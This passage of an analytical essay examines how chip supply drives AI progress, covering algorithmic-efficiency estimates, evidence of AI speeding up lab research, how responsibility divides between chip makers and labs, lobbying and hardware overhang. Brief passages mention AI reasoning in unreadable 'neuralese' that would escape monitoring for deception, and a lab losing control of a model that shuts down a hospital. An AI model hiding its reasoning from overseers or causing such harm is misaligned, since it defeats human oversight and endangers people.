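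*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. The 3.6-month doubling may therefore overstate how fast AI is getting better at research, the ability that matters most for whether AI can speed up its own development.

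### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress are extremely uncertain. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year that Barnett cites is narrower than the error bars on some individual studies. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects the main estimates, including two by Anson Ho and colleagues and one by Aaron Scher, who led the work on the draft treaty:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
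|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95% interval) |
| The newsletter essay | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |

Most researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute fell from each model to the next. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so there are few models to compare, and a single pair can lead to an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million.

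The true figure matters because faster algorithmic progress leaves less for chips to explain. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve by a factor of *a*, the direct contribution of compute to growth in *A* × *C* is

$$\frac{\ln 3.3}{\ln 3.3 + \ln a}$$

This is 52 per cent if *a* is 3, 34 per cent if it is 10 and 23 per cent if it is 60. But these percentages leave out the indirect effect, and some improvements in method may help a lab much more if it has more chips.

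*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that a better model design can bring larger gains when more computation is used for training. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the total efficiency gain would exceed 20,000-fold.

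Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Labs therefore seem to have gained a great deal by using a few good methods at ever larger scale, which required more chips. If this explains most algorithmic progress, slower chip growth would also slow that progress, even if researchers had just as many good ideas.

The study's weakness is that its largest experiments used 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so its figure for 10<sup>23</sup> extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. That figure also implies that methods improve only 2.2-fold a year at that scale, less than any estimate in the table. If the larger estimates are right, something else must account for the difference.

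Better training data may be the missing part. Developers now filter their data carefully, pay experts to write more, and use existing models to generate more. In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3 per cent of the compute. Somebody has to train the large model first, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders move ahead. But careful filtering and well-designed practice tasks can help leaders too, and may not depend on scale. According to the essay, AI had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

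### Could AI researchers escape the compute limit?

Chips would matter less if AI could do AI research and find enough improvements without more compute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) describes a workshop of experts who disagreed about whether this is likely. Some saw the use of AI in research as the start of full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

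The best evidence of an acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

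Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may depend less on benchmark tuning than other companies' models do.

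METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to chips.

Even without the redacted evidence, there is good reason to think that extra compute did some of the work. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but researchers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible lab gives them more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

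$$\text{pace of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

*L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *E* is research compute. Doubling both doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by only 46 per cent, and doubling the pace without extra compute would take 3.5 times as much labour. METR (2026) had published the same guess in July, in a note on how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers.

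If Anthropic increased research compute as fast as AI increased its researchers' productivity, the productivity gain accounts for 55 per cent of their combined effect and compute for 45 per cent. Tadepalli divides METR's 80 per cent in that ratio, attributing 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

The calculation depends on Anthropic having found the extra compute, but Anthropic hasn't published how much its researchers used. Chips were scarce, so running more experiments would have left fewer for customers or final training runs, and the company may have added less compute than Tadepalli assumes. On the other hand, Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. They can't do that indefinitely. Once they hold most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend much more on how many chips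 the factories make. Anthropic's faster pace therefore doesn't show that AI research can do without more chips.

Reports of very large productivity gains also need some caution. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research employees polled in March 2026 was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold rise in labour would have made progress 2.1 times as fast with no extra compute. Yet Anthropic estimated that Mythos made overall progress well under twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. People probably produce much more of some things, such as code, without getting research results four times as fast.

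Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment. This is a direct statement from a leading lab that compute sped up progress, but Google also sells compute and has an interest in people believing it.

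A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Either things changed quickly or the October measurements missed an effect that the lab's researchers had noticed. Google and Anthropic also measure progress differently, so the contrast between them may be smaller than it looks.

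Whether AI could eventually escape the limit depends on how much progress each round of research buys. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of AI also doubles the amount of research it can do. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of effort then takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before:

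| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 months | 7.9 months | 10.4 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |

Without more chips, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1, which people call a software intelligence explosion, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1. The newsletter essay cites estimates on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that methods improve threefold a year, and a tenfold rate would raise *r* considerably. But they also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower *r*.

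People who expect compute to remain a limit argue that researchers can't tell whether an idea works without testing it at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A million AI researchers who share the same chips could think of far more ideas than they could test, and most of their extra effort would be wasted.

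People who expect AI progress to escape these limits reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, learn more from small tests, and waste less compute on faulty code. They could also focus on improvements that work at any scale, such as better training data. This is a fair reply to the claim that progress would stop without new chips, but a less convincing reason to think it would accelerate indefinitely, because the savings from avoiding waste run out once little waste is left. The newsletter essay argues that the limits are probably strong enough to prevent an explosion, but still gives a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in methods within a single year. It appeared before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led many people to expect faster progress.

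### The measurement that would settle it

None of the evidence so far separates the effect of research compute from the effect of AI assistance, because labs have been increasing both together. A lab could separate them by randomly assigning research teams a full or half compute budget for six months, giving every team the same AI tools, and not letting teams share discoveries until the end. The lab would then test each team's best methods in a large training run and measure how much compute those methods saved.

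| Progress of teams with half the compute, compared with the others | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| About 50% | Experiments are the limit, as Whitfill and colleagues assume |
| About 73% | Greenblatt's formula is right |
| Close to 100% | AI researchers can largely make up for missing chips |

The experiment needs the large training run at the end because a method that saves compute in a small test may save none at full size. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether the limit weakens as AI gets better at research. A lab would lose some progress by running the experiment, but would learn how to divide billions of dollars between chips and staff. Publication is a harder problem because the result would be valuable to competitors. METR or a government could check the data and publish only the percentage.

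Until a lab does this, labs could take an easier step and report to an outside evaluator how much compute they use each quarter for experiments, separately from compute for final training runs and customers. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew much faster in 2026 than before, Tadepalli is probably right about why its progress sped up. If it grew at the usual rate, AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speedup, and extra chips speed up research less than the Whitfill model implies.

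## Can the chip makers' effect be separated from that of AI labs?

Chips speed up AI only when somebody uses them. A shareholder in a chip maker may therefore feel that the labs are responsible for what they build, while a lab could reply that it would have built nothing without the chips. The two businesses also overlap so much that it can be hard to tell chip makers from labs.

### Labs that design chips and chip makers that fund labs

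Google designs its TPU with help from the American chip company Broadcom (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*) and trains its Gemini models on it. Google has also invested in Anthropic, a rival of its own lab, and rents TPUs to it. Cen and colleagues found public documents linking Google and Anthropic in 44 months since November 2022, with investment in 40 of those months and the supply of goods or services in 34.

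Amazon, another investor in Anthropic, designs the Trainium chip. Its Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic is probably the only or main user, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a competing lab that is now part of SpaceX.

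OpenAI has no parent company that makes chips, so it has turned to chip companies. In October 2025, it announced that Broadcom would help it develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs. The same month, AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI can buy them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises, so it could become one of AMD's largest shareholders.

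More often, the chip maker owns part of the lab. ASML paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 per cent of the French lab Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and bought $58.1 billion of other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Nvidia's next quarterly filing was due on 4 December but was likely to be late, so its August filing has the latest full terms. Nvidia (2026) reported these arrangements as of late July, along with a guarantee it gave in August:

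| Arrangement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares and similar stakes in other companies | About $96 billion |
| Further investments promised to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, with conditions | $25 billion |
| Guarantees for an OpenAI affiliate's data-centre leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion |
| Cloud capacity that Nvidia will pay for if other customers don't use it | $36 billion |
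| Cloud capacity for Nvidia's own open models and self-driving software | $29 billion |

The Ohio guarantees cover part of the rent and power payments if OpenAI's affiliate defaults. They apply to about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. The first phase should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. In return for the guarantees, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

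Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's systems. Critics of such deals have asked whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Nvidia keeps about 75 per cent of its revenue after production costs, so if $10 billion of investment came back as chip orders, the chips would cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia would in effect have exchanged them for shares in the lab. While chips are scarce, such an investment mainly determines which lab gets them.

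Nvidia also trains models, including the Nemotron family, which anyone can download. For its 2028 financial year alone, it has committed $8 billion to cloud capacity for this work and its self-driving software, which is more than Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025, reportedly $6.8 billion. In November, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

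An investor can't avoid these links by choosing shares carefully. When Nvidia was worth $3.7 trillion in mid-November, $1,000 of its shares included about $26 of stakes in other companies, many of them in AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, designs chips, sells cloud computing and runs a frontier lab, and people who buy its shares can't choose how much to invest in each.

### How much of the output reaches the labs

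Owning chips and using them are very different things. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. But they rent much of it to other companies and use some to choose advertisements and rank posts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025:

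| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The chips used by the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take months to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. The labs were therefore using 38 to 51 per cent of the working chips. Most of the rest probably served smaller AI developers, people running open models, and AI that recommends content or generates video.

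OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of all the AI compute ever sold rose from about 9 per cent to about 15 per cent in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's nearly sixfold, while the world's stock tripled. Where new chips go matters more to an investor, and the two labs' growth in 2025 equalled nearly 18 per cent of that year's sales. If two labs with a fifth of the world's compute quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent after five, by which point making more chips would be almost the same as expanding those labs.

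Some chip makers' output is tied much more closely to frontier AI labs than others'. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, so it was using at most about 13 per cent of them. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training. By contrast, Epoch AI calculates that about 58 per cent of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity served Anthropic, assuming those chips supplied half of Anthropic's power. Expanding Trainium production therefore probably helps a frontier lab more per chip than expanding Nvidia's production does.

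These shares also depend on how companies do their accounting. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Amazon does the same with Anthropic's. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips and, before 2026, recorded only a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Counting these chips differently could change either lab's total by 10 to 25 per cent.

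### When both are necessary

Even if we know that a lab used a sixth of a company's chips, we don't know how much of the lab's effect the company caused. Suppose a dangerous model needs both chips from one maker and researchers at one lab. The usual way to measure an effect is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. By that test, the chip maker and the lab are each responsible for the whole model, so their effects add up to 200 per cent.

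The two figures are consistent, because each measures the effect of removing one company while the other stays. It would be wrong to add them, or to assume that if the lab caused all the harm, the chip maker caused none.

The effects of chip makers and AI labs can be separated almost completely for small changes, and an investor rarely has to decide whether a whole industry should exist. By Greenblatt's formula, one per cent more research compute raises the pace of AI progress by about 0.45 per cent, and one per cent more research labour raises it by about 0.55 per cent. Increasing both by one per cent raises it by one per cent, the sum of the separate effects. An investor can therefore estimate the effect of an extra batch of chips without first dividing the credit for AI between Nvidia and OpenAI.

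However, the estimate has to include how the labs respond. If a lab that gets one per cent more compute also hires half a per cent more researchers to use it, the pace rises by about 0.73 per cent instead of 0.45 per cent. Labs' demand also leads chip makers to order more from their suppliers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. A lab that signs a large contract may therefore be responsible for some of the chips made years later.

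### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

Someone who does want shares that add up to 100 per cent can use the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the companies join a project one at a time, in random order. Each is credited with whatever its arrival adds, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can achieve and there are *n* companies, company *i* gets

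$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With one chip maker and one lab, whichever arrives second completes the model. Each arrives second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half of the credit.

Now add another lab that could have built the same model with the same chips. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the model |
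|---|---|
| Chip maker, lab A, lab B | Lab A |
| Chip maker, lab B, lab A | Lab B |
| Lab A, chip maker, lab B | Chip maker |
| Lab B, chip maker, lab A | Chip maker |
| Lab A, lab B, chip maker | Chip maker |
| Lab B, lab A, chip maker | Chip maker |

The chip maker completes the model in four of the six orders and each lab in one, so the chip maker gets two-thirds of the effect and each lab gets a sixth. Under the simple comparison, each lab can claim to have had no effect, because the other lab would have built the model without it.

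With *n* interchangeable labs, the chip maker's share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or five-sixths if there are five. Announcing Nvidia's results in August 2026, Jensen Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that there were now many more (Nvidia, 2026). He meant this as good news for shareholders, but by this arithmetic it also increases Nvidia's share of responsibility. Competition between chip makers has the opposite effect. If there are *m* interchangeable chip makers, their combined share is

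$$\frac{n}{m+n}$$

which is five-eighths for three chip makers and five labs.

Separating the effects is harder still when one company both makes chips and trains models. Suppose Google could build the model alone, while Nvidia and OpenAI could build it only together. Google's Shapley value is then two-thirds, and Nvidia's and OpenAI's are one-sixth each. But if only one of the three had stayed out, the model would still exist, so by the simple comparison none of them made a difference.

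### What the shares leave out

All these numbers depend on whom we count. A lab also needs TSMC to make the chips and ASML to supply the machines. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and one lab are all necessary and count separately, each gets a quarter. The chip industry's share then rises from half to three-quarters only because we counted more companies.

The calculation also treats the harm as all or nothing and the labs as identical. But one lab may test its models carefully while another doesn't, and if only the careless lab would have caused a disaster, the labs aren't interchangeable. Averaging over every order is also a convention. Shapley showed that his value is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable-sounding conditions, such as giving equal shares to companies that contribute equally to every group. But these conditions only concern what companies contribute, not what they know or intend.

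The Shapley value can't determine who is morally responsible. If a lab needs electricity from a particular utility, the utility gets a third of the total, the same share as the lab and the chip maker. Few people would blame the utility as much as a lab that skipped its safety tests. Blame usually also depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, how easily it could have prevented it, and whether it had a right to do what it did.

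Shares can also make responsibility look smaller than it is. A lab's share falls from a half to a sixth when a rival appears, but the lab still has just as much reason to test its model. Cen and colleagues describe earlier research on this "many hands" problem, in which people who work on one part of an AI system may take responsibility only for that part and ignore harm elsewhere in the supply chain.

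### What business-conduct standards ask

The standards that governments have agreed for companies don't divide responsibility into percentages. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) distinguish three ways a company can be connected to harm, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the same distinctions in its guidelines for multinational companies. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

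| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A lab loses control of a model, which shuts down a hospital | Prevent or stop it, and help repair the damage |
| It contributes to the harm | A chip maker offers the lab cheaper chips if it releases the model before finishing its tests | Stop contributing, press the lab to act, and help repair the damage |
| Its products are directly linked to the harm | A chip maker sells ordinary chips to a cloud company, which rents them to the lab | Press the lab and the cloud company to act, and consider ending the relationship if they don't |

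The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most for chip makers. Under the OECD's 2018 guidance, a contribution must be substantial, which depends on how far the company encouraged the harm, whether it could have known about it, and whether it did anything to reduce it. By that test, most chip sales would link Nvidia to a lab's harm but would not count as contributing to it. A chip maker that kept supplying a customer after learning of a serious danger would be closer to contributing.

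Nvidia's guarantees to OpenAI go beyond an ordinary sale because they help a particular lab get a data centre it might otherwise struggle to finance. Helping a lab grow doesn't by itself encourage it to behave dangerously, but the guarantees give Nvidia leverage, which both standards expect companies to use. If Nvidia can get OpenAI to use its hardware almost exclusively in return for this support, it can also ask for safety commitments.

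This approach suits AI risk better than the Shapley value in one respect, because each company has its own duties, which don't shrink when others have duties too. Under the UN principles, companies should also deal first with harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible, and a global catastrophe would be both. But the principles were written mainly for abuses that people can recognise, such as forced labour, whereas companies disagree about whether training a larger model is dangerous at all. The standards are also not binding in themselves, although each government following the OECD guidelines has to set up an office where anyone can complain about a company.

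### What carbon accounting would count

Banks and investment funds face a similar problem when they report the greenhouse gases of the companies they finance. Many follow the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry group whose method for listed companies is

$$\text{financed emissions} = \frac{\text{value of the holding}}{\text{value of the company, including its debt}} \times \text{company's emissions}$$

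One could count chips in the same way. If a chip maker worth $4 trillion produced 10 million H100-equivalents a year, a $10,000 holding would account for 0.025 of a chip each year. This figure is easy to calculate, and the figures for all shareholders and lenders add up to the company's total output.

But the accounting figure doesn't measure how much the investor changed production. If half a cent of each dollar spent on existing shares reaches the company, the $10,000 purchase gives it $50. At about $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that would pay for 0.00125 of a chip, a twentieth of the accounting figure, and even that assumes the company spends it all on production. The accounting figure also changes with the share price. Nvidia's value has fallen from more than $5 trillion to $3.7 trillion, so the same $10,000 would now account for at least 35 per cent more of its output.

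Carbon accounting methods wouldn't separate the chip makers' effect from that of the labs. Under the usual rules for companies, an airline reports the emissions from its flights, and the aircraft maker reports the same emissions as coming from products it sold. The rules allow this because each company could help reduce them. An equivalent rule for AI would put a training run in the accounts of the lab, the cloud company and the chip maker. An investor could use those accounts to see whether one company's involvement was growing, but an investor with shares in all three would count the same training run three times.

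The direct estimate of what a purchase changes is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to buy a share. The business-conduct standards are more useful to someone who already owns shares and wants to know what to ask of the company.

### Lobbying

A chip maker can also influence AI risk in ways that don't depend on how labs use its chips. Lobbying is the clearest case, particularly when chip makers and labs disagree. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have required chip makers to offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Anthropic and Microsoft supported it. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

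A leading lab supported the bill, so Nvidia's influence against it can't be attributed to labs in general. It is still hard to say how much influence Nvidia had, because White House officials also opposed the bill and might have stopped it without Nvidia's help. The victory may also have changed less than it seemed, since a similar idea appeared a few weeks later in the conditions for selling H200s to China.

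The effect of lobbying depends on how much it changes the chance of a decision. Suppose a chip maker spends $5 million on lobbying and raises from 50 to 55 per cent the chance that Congress rejects a limit on chip production. If the limit would have prevented the production of 200,000 chips, the lobbying adds 10,000 chips on average, at $500 each, far less than each chip costs to produce. These figures are invented, but rules affect so many chips that a small change in the odds can have more effect than a large investment. A shareholder who worries about AI risk may therefore achieve more by asking what a company lobbies for than how many chips it makes.

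Chip makers also lobby through their trade association, as they did over the Chip Security Act, and cloud companies and labs share their interest in plentiful electricity. When several of these groups campaign for the same rule and any one of them might have succeeded alone, the problem is the same as with the two interchangeable labs. In every case, the officials who make the decision share the responsibility.

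### Choosing customers

When chips are scarce, a chip maker also decides who gets them. If it sends *N* chips to lab A instead of lab B, the total stays the same and risk changes by

$$N \times (\rho_A - \rho_B)$$

where ρ is the extra risk from each chip at that lab. The choice belongs to the chip maker, but its effect still depends on how the labs behave, so this isn't an effect of the chip maker alone. It is easier to judge than total output, though, because people who disagree about whether the world needs more chips may still agree that a careful lab should get them before a careless one.

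Nvidia has less control over which labs use its chips than its market share suggests. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, which can rent the chips to anyone the law allows. If Nvidia refused to sell to a lab, the lab could rent the chips from one of Nvidia's customers.

Refusing to sell chips to a lab would work only if Nvidia also made cloud companies promise not to rent to that lab, and checked that they complied. Nvidia already plans to make some foreign cloud companies use its location-tracking tool, so conditions of this kind are possible. But Nvidia is so dominant that cutting off a lab would probably lead to a competition lawsuit, especially if Nvidia owned shares in the lab's rivals. Google and Amazon can set conditions more easily because they rent their own chips directly to labs, know roughly how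 much each lab uses, and can write safety requirements into the contract.

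## Does slower chip growth reduce the danger or store it up?

Some people who want to delay dangerous AI doubt that a delay would make anyone safer. They worry about hardware overhang, which is existing compute that a later change in software or policy could turn into a sudden jump in capability. If a delay ended in such a jump, people would have more time before the change, but the change would be faster and more dangerous.

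People often confuse two claims about overhang. One is that pausing AI development while chips accumulate makes the later jump larger. The other is that slowing the growth of chips makes it smaller. Both can be true. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years and then lift the ban:

| Yearly growth in the world's chips during the ban | Compute available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Threefold, as in 2025 | 243 times as much |
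| 30 per cent | 3.7 times as much |
| None, because factories only replace old chips | The same |

Anyone who opposes a pause because of overhang therefore has a reason to want fewer chips.

Slower chip growth can still store up some danger. Researchers keep improving their methods while chips are scarce, and those methods make later chips more useful. But those chips would normally arrive gradually, because a new factory takes two to three years to build, whereas a ban on training can end overnight. Chips could arrive faster if a limit on production had left finished factories idle, since their owners could restart them quickly.

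### Bostrom on faster hardware, and Altman on earlier AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that faster hardware progress makes overhang more likely. Programmers have less time to explore what each generation of computers can do, so they are more likely to discover how to build powerful AI long after computers became fast enough to run it. The AI would then have computing power to spare from the start. Bostrom expected this to speed up the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and leave people less time to correct mistakes. The AI would also be harder to contain if it needed only a few processors, and small, possibly careless projects could compete with large ones.

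Bostrom also saw some advantages in faster hardware. A fast change is more likely to leave a single organisation in charge, which might prevent later conflicts, and superintelligence could remove other threats to humanity. On balance, he thought it was probably undesirable, but that people had so little influence over it that they should concentrate on other ways to reduce the risk. Since then, export controls have shown that governments can at least influence who gets the chips.

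In a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used overhang as a reason to build AI sooner. He wrote that short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the world's compute doubles every year whatever AI companies do, AI that arrives three years earlier will have an eighth as much compute available to it.

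A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production, about 66 times what the world spent on chip-making equipment in 2023. Altman later denied having said he was raising that much. But OpenAI has since placed very large orders for chips, including 10 gigawatts of chips it is designing with Broadcom.

More chips can both speed up AI and increase the overhang. If compute doubles every year and superintelligence arrives in eight years, there will be 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, times as much compute as today. If extra investment makes compute triple every year and superintelligence arrives in six, there will be 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, times as much. Altman's argument from 2023 therefore doesn't support a large expansion of chip production. It also assumes that AI progress doesn't affect the chip supply, but ChatGPT's release led to a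 rush to buy AI chips.

A defender of Altman would be partly right to say that chips in daily use aren't an overhang, because people see what AI can do with them and have time to adapt. The five leading labs were using 38 to 51 per cent of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and if they all divided their compute as OpenAI did, about half of their share went to research and training. Switching every working chip to AI research would therefore have increased research compute only about four or five times. That jump would be significant, but far smaller than the one after a five-year ban during which chips kept tripling every year.

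### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past cases of overhang, in which a technology stopped advancing while the things it depended on kept improving, then caught up quickly when work resumed. He found no clear example.

One likely reason is that skills and suppliers disappear during a pause. The United States built almost no new nuclear reactors for decades, while computers and materials improved a great deal. When a company in Georgia completed two, they were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

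AI may be different, because a working program can run on a million chips as soon as its owner gets access to them. AI has also had such a jump before. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet made errors on 15 per cent of the images in a well-known recognition contest, compared with 26 per cent for its nearest rival. Its designers had trained it on two Nvidia chips made for video games. Such chips had been on sale for years before most researchers realised how much they could do for neural networks. Even so, the industry took about a decade to go from two chips to training runs on tens of thousands. The historical record is a reason to doubt that a jump would follow any pause, but that reason is weak if the chips are already installed and connected.

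### Why Plan A lets compute grow

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would deliberately let chips accumulate. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the United States and China had not agreed to slow down. The two governments restrict new methods but let compute grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. The world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. AI stops improving in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, while people work on making more capable AI safe.

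The plan relies on compute partly because it may be safer to make AI more capable by making models larger than by making their designs cleverer. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which a person or another AI can check for signs of deception. A model might reason more efficiently in long lists of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Developers with plenty of chips can build capable AI without it. Bostrom instead expected abundant hardware to encourage brute-force designs that people understood poorly. He may still be right that people understand little of how these models work inside, but readable reasoning gives people a way to monitor them that he did not anticipate.

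Chips would also run the AIs that do safety research. Plan A would use billions of copies of expert-level AI to study alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Other AIs would check their work.

In a discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project argued that progress from compute is also harder for a secret project to copy than progress from better methods, which can be stolen by copying a file. The scenario assumes a hidden Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the project has a two-hundredth of the world's research compute. If ten times less compute makes research three to five times slower, the project would need between 13 and 41 years to do what everyone else could do in one, even if its chips lasted that long.

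The team prefers progress through compute only under an agreement that both countries can reverse. It also expects methods to improve somewhat anyway, because solving alignment probably requires some of the same discoveries.

### How much faster would an intelligence explosion be?

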